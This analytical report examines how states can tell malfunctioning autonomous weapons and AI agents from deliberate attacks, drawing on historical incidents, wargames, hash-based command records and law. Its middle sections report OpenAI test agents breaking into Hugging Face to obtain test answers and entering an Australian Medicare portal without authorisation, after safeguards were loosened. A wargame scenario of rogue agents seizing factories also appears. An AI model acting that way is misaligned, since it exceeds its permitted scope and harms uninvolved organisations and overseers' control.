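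In the scenario, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks in other countries. The players must advise the president while nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, after the government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking control of factories, for reasons nobody understands.

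In the first half, all four groups debated who was responsible. The response they preferred and the role they wanted China to play both depended on the answer.

| Suspect | What players wanted to do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
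| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

Smith and colleagues summarise notetakers' records, so their results do not show how many players suspected China or how confident those players were. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. This is a reason to expect hasty decisions, because a government that has just lost 26 people will nearly always fear another attack.

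### Why a wrong answer would be hard to reverse

The second half followed a prepared script whatever a group had recommended, so no group had to undo a mistake, but the options themselves would make that difficult. Suppose the president decides on the first day that China is responsible, accuses it publicly and sends ships towards Taiwan. Chinese leaders, who know they ordered nothing, see an unprovoked mobilisation and begin their own. A week later, with both navies at sea, the Americans learn that AI agents did it and need help shutting down networks from a government they have just accused of killing Americans. Smith and colleagues make the narrower point that it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and seek close cooperation with it at the same time.

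The opposite mistake would be easier to correct. A government that wrongly suspected a rogue agent and asked China for help would lose time and might reveal some of its weaknesses, but it could still mobilise afterwards. The delay would matter most if the cyberattack was meant to cover a move against Taiwan, as players who suspected China feared.

Players thought some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a quick way to trace an AI agent to its owner and, separately, a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In all four runs they wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue agent, preferably through a back channel set up beforehand. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents.

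*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Attribution was not among the six issues that dominated the discussions, probably because the scenario had already identified the attackers. But the officials had no independent way to assess the model and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. A government hit by an escaped AI agent would also depend on the developer, which would hold the records of the agent's instructions.

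### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a New York company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. In mid-July 2026 its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged an intrusion. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. It used an openly available model on its own computers because commercial AI models had refused to help, as their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

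Hugging Face assumed that an attacker had either got round the restrictions on a commercial model or used a model that had none, though it did not know which model had powered the agents and did not name a suspect. It distinguished real damage from "decoy activity", as if somebody had been trying to mislead it, and reported the incident to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) compared the intrusion with earlier attacks in which AI had written code or phishing emails, which suggests that AI was again somebody's tool. Hugging Face had correctly worked out that a machine was acting without step-by-step direction, but it could not tell from this whether anyone had chosen the target.

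The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced the activity to the same type of test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

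On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate their models' behaviour, but they still saw no connection to the intrusion. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

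Establishing the origin therefore took nine days from the start of the compromise. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, gives a similar figure. Neither company could easily have identified the origin from its own records. The server's name would also have fitted an outsider who had broken into OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's computers. OpenAI had the credentials but needed Hugging Face to confirm that they had been taken in the intrusion.

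Hugging Face quickly accepted OpenAI's explanation. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 21 July that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He had reasons to be charitable, since both companies' businesses depend on AI and they were already investigating together. The Record also reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, and that the companies' first accounts of how the agents got in were materially different. A hostile reader could have treated those differences as evidence of a lie.

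The fuller accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its report and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the June alert and the week in which OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its statements about third parties on 30 July and made clear that the test's maintainers had taken no part.

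Experts disagreed about how far the intrusion was a human decision. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argues that people had chosen to switch off safeguards and that talk of an AI acting on its own deflects some of the blame from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was more struck that the agent had apparently picked Hugging Face by itself. Both can be right, because OpenAI had told its models to attack a test target, and they attacked a real company to get the answers. If they had been weapons, this would count as a malfunction, but a government that had ordered its weapons to attack and loosened their restrictions would struggle to present the result as a pure accident.

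### The Australian Medicare portal

In Australia the victim did not notice the intrusion. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending for an internal test gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

OpenAI found the incident in a review it began after the breach of Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The later dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

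| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim noticed by itself | By about 13 July | No |
| Owner knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Owner told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from intrusion to notice | 9 | 84 |

OpenAI sent its 10 September notice to a public tip-off mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Nobody there saw it for almost 36 hours. In Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, concedes that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated the incident as low impact and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The prime minister's office heard about the incident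 on 19 September.

The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion 93 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the incident and 29 more to report it, and the notice then spent nine days inside the Australian government. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). A direct line to the right official would have shortened the last nine days, and a stricter reporting rule might have shortened the 29. Neither would have shortened the longest delay, which came before OpenAI found the incident.

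The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's delay in giving notice of the intrusion and the way it had done so. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the incident "utterly unacceptable" but said its impact was relatively minor. Ministers did not claim that OpenAI had meant to break in, but the government set up a taskforce whose work includes considering whether anyone had committed an offence.

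According to the tabled documents, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI's models may also have visited the websites of a state crime statistics bureau and a state health department. Marles described the contacts with all three sites as entirely normal. But an analyst who found the visits in June, with no company to explain them, could reasonably have suspected that someone was looking for a way into the government's systems.

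### What carries over to military systems

These were civilian systems run by companies, not weapons, but their behaviour makes one way of recognising a malfunction less reliable. In 1980, American officers distrusted a false warning caused by a faulty chip, partly because the numbers on their screens made no sense. OpenAI's agents behaved coherently, pursuing a goal over several days, adapting to obstacles and sharing what they had learned, so their actions looked like an operation. An agent that misunderstands its limits can competently attack the wrong target. The same could happen with an autonomous weapon that plans its own route and chooses when to strike.

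The owner's delay in learning what happened matters as much. If a government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models had attacked Hugging Face, it would probably have said, honestly, that it knew of no connection. Three days later OpenAI would have had to withdraw that answer. To a rival, a sincere denial followed by an admission would look much like a lie that had been found out. If the Soviets had asked controllers in Anchorage about flight 007 in 1983, the controllers would have given them similarly false reassurance.

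This problem would be smaller for most physical weapons. A crew usually notices when a missile has left its launcher, and a navy will look for a patrol drone that doesn't return. The victim may also have wreckage or a radar track. The closest military equivalent to OpenAI's agents is the software that armed forces use in cyber operations. It can act on a distant network without anyone on either side noticing. Participants in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that even short-lived autonomy in cyber operations could create new problems of control, escalation and attribution.

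OpenAI and Hugging Face also identified the source by comparing what each had found, which rival states might refuse to do. A state that told its rival which stolen credentials it had detected would reveal how well it could detect intruders. The rival would have to show where its software had been, possibly including places it was never supposed to be. The companies also had time, because nobody had died and Hugging Face could close the breach and wait for an answer. After a lethal strike, nine days would be a long time for a government to wait.

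### If the agents had come from a rival's laboratory

RAND's players considered a Chinese attack and a rogue AI agent as separate possibilities, each with its own response. They didn't quite address the case of an agent that escaped from a test at a Chinese company, which would be both Chinese in origin and unintended. Players said that an attack originating in China would be an act of war, and a government that followed that rule would stop investigating once it had traced the attack to China. They also wanted a separate way to tell accidents from deliberate attacks, which suggests that they saw this danger.

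The same facts in the July case might have looked different if Hugging Face had found the name of a Chinese company's server in its records. American investigators would have asked whether the company worked for the Chinese military and given little weight to its denials. A message from the company on 17 July, asking as a customer whether the breach had affected its data, might have looked like an attempt to find out how much the victim knew. When the company then explained that it had only been measuring how well its models could attack, not training them, officials would have taken this as an admission that it was building cyberweapons.

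Some evidence would still have pointed to an accident. The agents were after the answers to a test, which are of little use to an intelligence service. Hugging Face also found no sign of tampering with the public models and software its customers download. Sabotaging those files would have been far more valuable to a hostile state. However, investigators could have mistaken this restraint for espionage, since a spy would also avoid visible damage. That mistake would probably be less dangerous than believing the intrusion was an act of war, because states routinely spy on each other's networks without going to war over it.

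## How a state can prove that a strike was an error

A government that strikes a rival by mistake will say so, but so will a government that ordered the strike and wants to avoid the consequences. China rejected a detailed American account of the Belgrade bombing, and India's explanation of its stray missile changed within months. Denying intent is easy, so a victim needs evidence that a deliberate attacker would be unlikely to produce.

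Probability theory gives a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change the victim's mind:

odds of an accident afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of seeing this evidence after an accident ÷ chance of seeing it after an attack)

Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that the victim thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, and that 95 per cent of governments would deny intent after an accident and 80 per cent after an attack. A denial then raises the chance of an accident only from 50 to 54 per cent. If 60 per cent of governments would ground every weapon of the same type after an accident, but only 10 per cent after an attack, grounding them raises the chance from 50 to 86 per cent.

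In a crisis, the victim might initially put the chance of an accident at 10 per cent. The same grounding would raise that chance only to 40 per cent, so a reasonable government could still think it had probably been attacked.

### What the victim can see at once

The first evidence comes from the victim's own sensors, which require no cooperation from the weapon's owner. The victim can consider how many weapons were used, the value of what they hit, the state of the rival's other forces and what the rival does next. If a drone boat sinks a radar ship and no aircraft come through the gap in coverage, the sinking served no obvious purpose, which suggests an error. But a deliberate warning shot would have no follow-up either, and a commander who waits to see whether aircraft come may lose the chance to close the gap.

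Sometimes an officer has only their own judgment to go on when deciding whether an attack is real. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, describes the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Its crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and believed that the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, but its second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch because he did not think the ship was under attack.

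### Wreckage and the Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, relaying an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators had launched it and about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. Specialists who examined the wreckage found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have steered the drones or called them off.

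Two of the drones contained a small computer that sells for as little as $249. Its data were not encrypted, so the specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified the drone's targets. They concluded that the software was most likely looking for propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on the same investigation, instead says the computers were found in the wreckage of other Russian drones. If so, the evidence of what this drone was looking for is less direct.

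The wreckage was good evidence that software had made the final choice of target, but not of what the people who launched the drone wanted. They may have regarded the petrol station as a military fuel supply or wanted to frighten civilians, and the code would probably be the same either way. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station, so hitting that building was probably a malfunction in the sense used here, even though the attack was deliberate. Russia could truthfully say that it had not meant to hit the apartments and still be responsible for sending the drone.

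The same evidence would be more useful after a stray flight in peacetime. If investigators at Rēzekne had found a computer with pictures of the Russian port of Primorsk, they would have had strong evidence that nobody had sent the drones to Latvia. The pictures would be hard to fake if the drone navigated by them, because images of Primorsk could not have guided it to Rēzekne. But a drone that relied on satellite navigation could carry misleading images and still reach its real target.

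Investigators will not always be able to read the weapon's software. A military that expects an enemy to capture its weapons has good reason to encrypt their software, and then only the owner can unlock it. An offer of the key would be valuable evidence because the owner has something to lose by making it. The rival would learn what the weapon looks for, and perhaps how to fool it.

Even if investigators can read a drone's software, they may not learn why it made a mistake. A list of target types shows what the drone was supposed to attack, but not why it mistook a fishing boat for a patrol boat. To find out, investigators would have to run the software on the images the camera recorded and see whether it made the same mistake. NORAD's staff traced the faulty chip in June 1980 in a similar way, by running their computers in the same configuration until the false attack reappeared. They could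 not reproduce the false alarm of 1979. With a drone, the recording may also be lost in the explosion.

A weapon's software is more informative than its exterior. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that only follows a target picked by an operator. Until someone recovers the wreckage, the victim may not know which kind struck it.

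### Records of human commands

The owner's records would help more, if the victim could trust them. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) described how to make such records hard to alter. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want a treaty banning autonomous weapons. They thought it almost impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, so they looked for a way to check afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular shot.

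Under their proposal, the operator's console would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record. A device at the console would store the time of the command and a hash of the record. They call the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash. SHA-256, a widely used method, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, or about 10⁷⁷, so there is practically no chance that an altered record would have the same hash as the original.

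Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes, which would reveal nothing about the engagements. A second glass box, on the weapon, would record when the weapon fired and receive the hash from the console by radio. If another state questioned a strike, the owner would produce its record and the inspectors would check it against the hash. The command could have caused the shot only if the console's time was earlier than the weapon's. In 2024, Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* still argued that secure records could prove human control.

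The proposal was designed to prove that a human gave the order, but an owner claiming a malfunction has to prove that nobody did. This is harder, because leaving a command out of the records is easier than forging one. If the weapon's box recorded a shot and no console had a matching command, that would be some evidence of a malfunction. But an attacker could produce the same records by giving the order from a console the inspectors did not know about.

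Human mistakes would be easier to prove. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had kept such a record, it would have shown that their screen identified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile. The hash would have proved that nobody had edited the recording since. It could not have proved that the display was genuine, but an attacker would have had to fake it before firing.

An autonomous weapon's orders might be the most useful record. A state could calculate a hash of the mission file, including the permitted area and target types, and deposit it with a third party before launch. If the weapon then struck outside that area, the state could release the file and show that the weapon had not followed its orders. The box on the weapon would have to hash the file that the weapon received, so that an attacker could not deposit a harmless file and load a different one. Gubrud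 and Altmann did not propose this, but it would use the same devices.

Owners would want to release only part of a record, since a full one could reveal a sensor's range or an operator's tactics. Gubrud and Altmann expected states to disclose selected details. But a single hash can confirm only the whole file, so the console would have to hash each part separately, such as every ten seconds of video.

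A ban on autonomous weapons could make owners less willing to admit a malfunction. The proposed treaty would forbid states from letting machines select and engage targets by themselves, except for a few defensive systems under human supervision. A government that said its drone had fired by itself would be admitting to something the treaty prohibits. It might prefer to blame an operator, even if the machine was at fault.

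Command records would also arrive too late for the first decisions. Inspectors would need days to fetch and check them, while a patrol boat's crew might have only seconds to act. But an owner that has already deposited a hash cannot later rewrite its record to support a more favorable account. India could have benefited from this in 2022, when Pakistan treated each change in India's account as a reason to doubt it.

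### Apologies, payments and grounded weapons

An apology can hurt a leader politically when the public is nationalist, but a guilty government could decide that the embarrassment was worth it. An early admission is better evidence of an error, because an attacker that wanted to stay hidden would have no reason to come forward before the victim knew whose weapon it was. Ukraine's admission that the drones at Rēzekne were its own would have been stronger evidence if Latvia had not already suspected it.

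Compensation is usually too late and too small to prove much about intent. The United States settled with Iran more than seven years after it shot down Iran Air flight 655. It agreed within three months to pay for the dead and injured in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but the $4.5 million was a tiny fraction of the cost of the air campaign. A state that had gained something important from a deliberate strike could afford to pay that much. Compensation may still help the government that was attacked explain to its public why it is not retaliating.

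Grounding every weapon of the same type is better evidence because it takes effect at once and weakens the owner's defences, as it did with the Patriot units in 2003. The victim can partly check the grounding by watching whether patrols stop. It also removes the risk that the same flaw will cause another strike.

If a state grounds its weapons after a strike, the victim can more easily distinguish an accident from the start of a larger attack. Grounding does less to rule out a deliberate single strike, because a state that planned only one, as a warning, would lose little by doing so. In a crisis, a state whose weapon did malfunction may refuse to ground its weapons because it fears that the victim will take advantage. The victim could make grounding easier by promising to hold its own forces back for a few days.

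The owner can also help stop a weapon that is still moving, by sending a self-destruct command or giving the victim the weapon's position and speed so that the victim can shoot it down. An attacker would be unlikely to do either while its weapon could still succeed. Pakistan asked in 2022 why the Indian missile had not destroyed itself. A warning with the missile's course would have been better evidence of an error than the statement India issued two days later.

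### The agreements of 1971 and 1972

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made some of these acts obligatory by signing an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each side agreed to improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. They had to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner also had to make every effort to disarm or destroy it before it did damage.

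They also had to tell each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create such a risk. Each had to announce planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory towards the other. They would send urgent messages over the hotline set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The 1971 agreement did not require the owner to prove anything. It was useful because both sides had promised to warn each other, so if a government stayed silent while its missile flew towards the other, the victim could reasonably take that silence as a sign of intent. But the agreement covered only nuclear weapons and a small set of related events, so it would not have applied to a conventional drone that sank a patrol boat.

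The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with more ordinary encounters. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely, and aircraft had been flying low over ships. The agreement required ships to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision. It banned ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, and banned aircraft from simulating attacks on ships or dropping objects near them. Commanders used agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres, and each government gave at least three to five days' notice of activities at sea that would endanger ships or aircraft.

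After a collision or other incident, the two navies exchanged information through their naval attachés, and they met every year to review the agreement. Officers could discuss photographs and logs with people who understood ships, without ministers having to defend a public position. A government would need a similar channel after a malfunction. The rules also made some errors easier to recognise, since a ship that aimed its guns at another was breaking a rule both sides had accepted.

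The rules worked because a human crew could follow them and answer for breaking them. A captain could explain why he had turned, but the owner of an autonomous boat would have to reconstruct the reason from its data before explaining it at the annual meeting.

### A proposed agreement for autonomous systems

In their CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 agreement. States would agree on how their autonomous craft should behave, mainly in the air and at sea, and could share information before sending them into disputed areas. Officers would have a way to consult one another, possibly including a hotline for incidents in progress.

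A rival cannot inspect a drone's code, but it can see what the drone does. Horowitz and Scharre therefore favour rules about visible behaviour, such as requiring craft never to fire first and always to fire back. A government could also announce this rule on its own. If every state adopted it, no working craft would start a fight. If a drone shot first anyway, the victim would know that the drone had broken its owner's declared rule, but might still wonder whether the declaration had been a lie.

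They also suggest marking autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals that show how much autonomy they have, and keeping them out of some areas. A mark could mislead a rival that trusted it but misunderstood it. Operators have misunderstood their own automated systems, so an outsider would be more likely to make that mistake. Keeping craft out of disputed areas is also hard, because a state may feel that the absence of its drones weakens its claim to the territory.

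States would also have strong reasons to break the rules. Horowitz and Scharre draw a comparison with maritime prize law, which governed when a warship could attack or seize other ships. Submarines in the First World War could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule against firing first could face a similar problem if a swarm could win by attacking before the other side's swarm responded.

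Secrecy would make an investigation difficult even if both states followed the rules. To explain a malfunction fully, a state would have to reveal what confused its weapon, and a rival could then confuse the state's other weapons in the same way. India kept the evidence about its missile even from a court martial. An agreement could reduce this problem by letting a neutral technical body see the data and report only whether they were consistent with an error, but both states would have to trust its staff.

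An agreement that made accidents easier to excuse could also encourage false excuses. A state might sink a patrol boat deliberately, then follow the procedure for malfunctions by calling the hotline and expressing regret. To discourage this, the agreement could set fixed penalties for every claim of malfunction, such as paying compensation and grounding the weapons for a month. The penalties would fall mainly on states that used the excuse repeatedly, which would keep losing the use of their weapons. But if the penalties were too severe, states would deny genuine accidents.

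### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreements from 1998 and 2014 on encounters between their ships and aircraft, but Horowitz and Scharre note that these have not ended dangerous incidents. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that the two militaries met under the 1998 agreement in November 2026 and reviewed the rules for encounters. Officers could discuss a stray drone at such meetings, though the article does not mention autonomous systems.

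On 25 September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a new, separate channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and neither quoted passage defines an incident.

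Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with cases like the breach of Hugging Face. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to be used only for more serious incidents, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

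Triolo's first condition matters most for the delays in 2026, because a government cannot pass on a warning that its own companies have not given it. OpenAI did not know for days that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said preparations for the next round of talks had begun. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both governments had set the round for 27 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the plan was to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would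 happen after an alert.

Relations have since worsened. On 1 December, after months of improving ties, China accused the United States of smearing its business environment, though Trump and Xi still expected to meet in Miami later that month (WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). Triolo thought an incident channel could stay useful when tensions rise, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

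It is also unclear whether the channel would cover weapons. Treasury leads the talks for the United States, and the public discussion has been about companies' models. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. No written statement after the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work.

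A single shot by a patrol drone is probably not a "major military operation", so the understanding may not cover the most likely kind of malfunction. If China or the United States treated the understanding as a promise, it would have the same drawback as a treaty ban, because an owner that blamed its software would admit that no human had been in charge.

### Is an unintended strike an armed attack?

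The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". If an unintended strike is not an armed attack, a victim that retaliates with force breaks the law, even if it can prove whose weapon hit it.

The International Court of Justice considered a related question in its Oil Platforms judgment of November 2003. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, an American-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms three days later, and attacked more in April 1988 after a mine damaged the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts. Iran sued, and the United States argued that it had acted in self-defence.

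The Court held that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible for an armed attack, and that it had not done so. Mines found near the frigate had serial numbers matching those on an Iranian minelaying ship, but the judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A victim with only wreckage from a rival's drone might face the same difficulty, especially if a third state could have captured or diverted the drone.

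The judges also considered whether the weapons had been aimed at the United States. They observed that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that particular tanker, only programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. They also found no evidence that Iran had laid its mines specifically against American ships. Like such a missile or mine, an autonomous weapon can hit a target that nobody chose. If an attack must be aimed at its victim, the sinking of a patrol boat by a drone that strayed over a border would not count as one.

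Reading that much into the judgment is risky. The Court mentioned aim as one of several reasons and did not set a general rule that an armed attack must be intentional. It also left open the possibility that mining a single warship could justify self-defence. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, objected that a state should not have to show that an attacker had specifically aimed at it, since that would protect attackers who fire indiscriminately.

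Even after an armed attack, a state may use only force that is necessary and proportionate. The Court found that attacking the platforms had not been necessary, partly because the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on them, though it had complained about mines and attacks on shipping. If a stray weapon has already exploded and its owner has grounded the rest, it is hard to argue that bombing the owner's base is necessary to prevent further strikes. The crew of a second patrol boat has a much stronger case for shooting down a drone that is still heading toward them.

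The victim of a malfunction may also honestly mistake it for an attack and retaliate. After the Vincennes shot down flight 655, the United States suggested that a state need not be legally responsible for using force when it mistakenly believes it is under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree. Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, tentatively accepts this if the mistake is honest and reasonable and the state is defending itself on the spot, with no time to deliberate. This exception would help a ship's captain far more than a cabinet that orders an airstrike two days later without asking the weapon's owner for an explanation.

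Scholars have begun to ask how much care a state must take with an AI system that can use force without a human decision. One view is that any mistaken attack breaks the law, however careful the state was. Another is that the state must have acted reasonably and in good faith, which would include training the system on good data, testing it in realistic conditions and reviewing whether it can comply with the laws of war. A stricter version would also require attempts to hack the system and trials against hostile AI systems before deployment.

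Suppose an underwater drone mistakes a foreign warship's lawful passage for an attack and sinks the ship. Under the reasonable-care view, the state that owns the drone might not have broken the law if it could show that it had tested the drone properly. The test results it would need could also help persuade the victim that the sinking was an error. But they would list the conditions in which the drone fails, so the state might rather lose the legal argument than publish them.

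An owner could instead plead force majeure, an unforeseeable event outside its control that made it impossible to obey the law. That plea is getting weaker, because AI systems are now well known to make mistakes and a state cannot plead force majeure over a risk it accepted. It would be stronger if another state had hacked the drone, or had secretly corrupted its training data despite the owner's reasonable security measures. The interfering state might then be responsible for the sinking, as Russia might be for Rēzekne if it deliberately steered the drones there. Either way, the owner would have to contact the victim at once and probably let it examine the evidence.

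Courts will not decide these questions in time to stop a retaliation. Leys argues that the law still matters in a crisis because military lawyers advise commanders, programmers may build legal rules into weapons, and the public judges a government partly by whether its use of force looks lawful. He thinks autonomous weapons could even help states avoid unintended escalation with the right rules.

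Those rules would have to cover fights that two machines start together. Imagine that one state's underwater drone uses sonar to examine another state's drone, which jams the signal. The first drone treats jamming as hostile and fires a warning shot. The second treats any shot as an attack and sinks the first. Each state could open its records and prove that its own drone had acted exactly as programmed.

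## Do more reliable weapons mean fewer mistaken retaliations?

A state whose weapons rarely malfunction causes fewer accidental strikes, but its rivals have less reason to believe that a strike was an accident. In a crisis, better reliability means fewer mistaken retaliations. In calmer times, a moderate improvement can mean more of them, because the victim may stop assuming that a strike could be an accident while malfunctions are still fairly common.

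The incidents from 1983 to 2026 can't test this directly, because nobody recorded how often the victims thought the other side's machines or crews failed. They are more useful for seeing what accompanied restraint.

### Ten incidents compared

The table leaves out the false warnings of 1979, 1980 and September 1983, when nothing was coming. In the ten cases it includes, something real reached the victim, which had to decide what it meant.

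| Incident (victim) | What went wrong | What the victim first believed | Damage | Political setting | Explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean airliner strays, 1983 (Soviet Union) | Crew set the autopilot wrongly | American spy plane | None | Tense | None before the attack | Fighter shot it down |
| Soviet shootdown of the airliner, 1983 (United States, South Korea) | Commanders misidentified it | Publicly, a knowing attack on civilians | 269 dead | Tense | Denial, then a charge of spying | American sanctions |
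| Iran Air 655, 1988 (Iran) | Cruiser's crew took it for a fighter | Deliberate attack | 290 dead | Clashes at sea | Wrong at first, corrected after almost seven weeks | Lawsuit |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 (Russia) | Launch notice never reached the radar crews | Possible missile attack | None | Unusually good relations | Sent in advance but lost | Alert of a few minutes |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 (China) | Americans chose the wrong building | Deliberate attack | 3 dead | NATO air war in a third country | Within a day | Suspended talks, demand for compensation |
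| Patriot radar, 2003 (American F-16 pilot) | Friendly radar locked on to the aircraft | Enemy battery | None | Invasion of Iraq | None in time | Pilot destroyed the radar |
| Indian missile, 2022 (Pakistan) | Crew launched it by mistake | Publicly undecided | Minor | Fairly calm | After two days, later changed | Protest, demand for a joint inquiry |
| Drones over Poland, 2025 (Poland) | Perhaps jamming, probably nothing | Deliberate incursion | Little from the drones | War next door | Denial | NATO aircraft shot down up to four drones |
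| Rēzekne oil depot, 2026 (Latvia) | Probably jamming or spoofing | Russian attack or stray Ukrainian drones | Four empty tanks | Friendly with the owner | Admission after three days | None against Ukraine |
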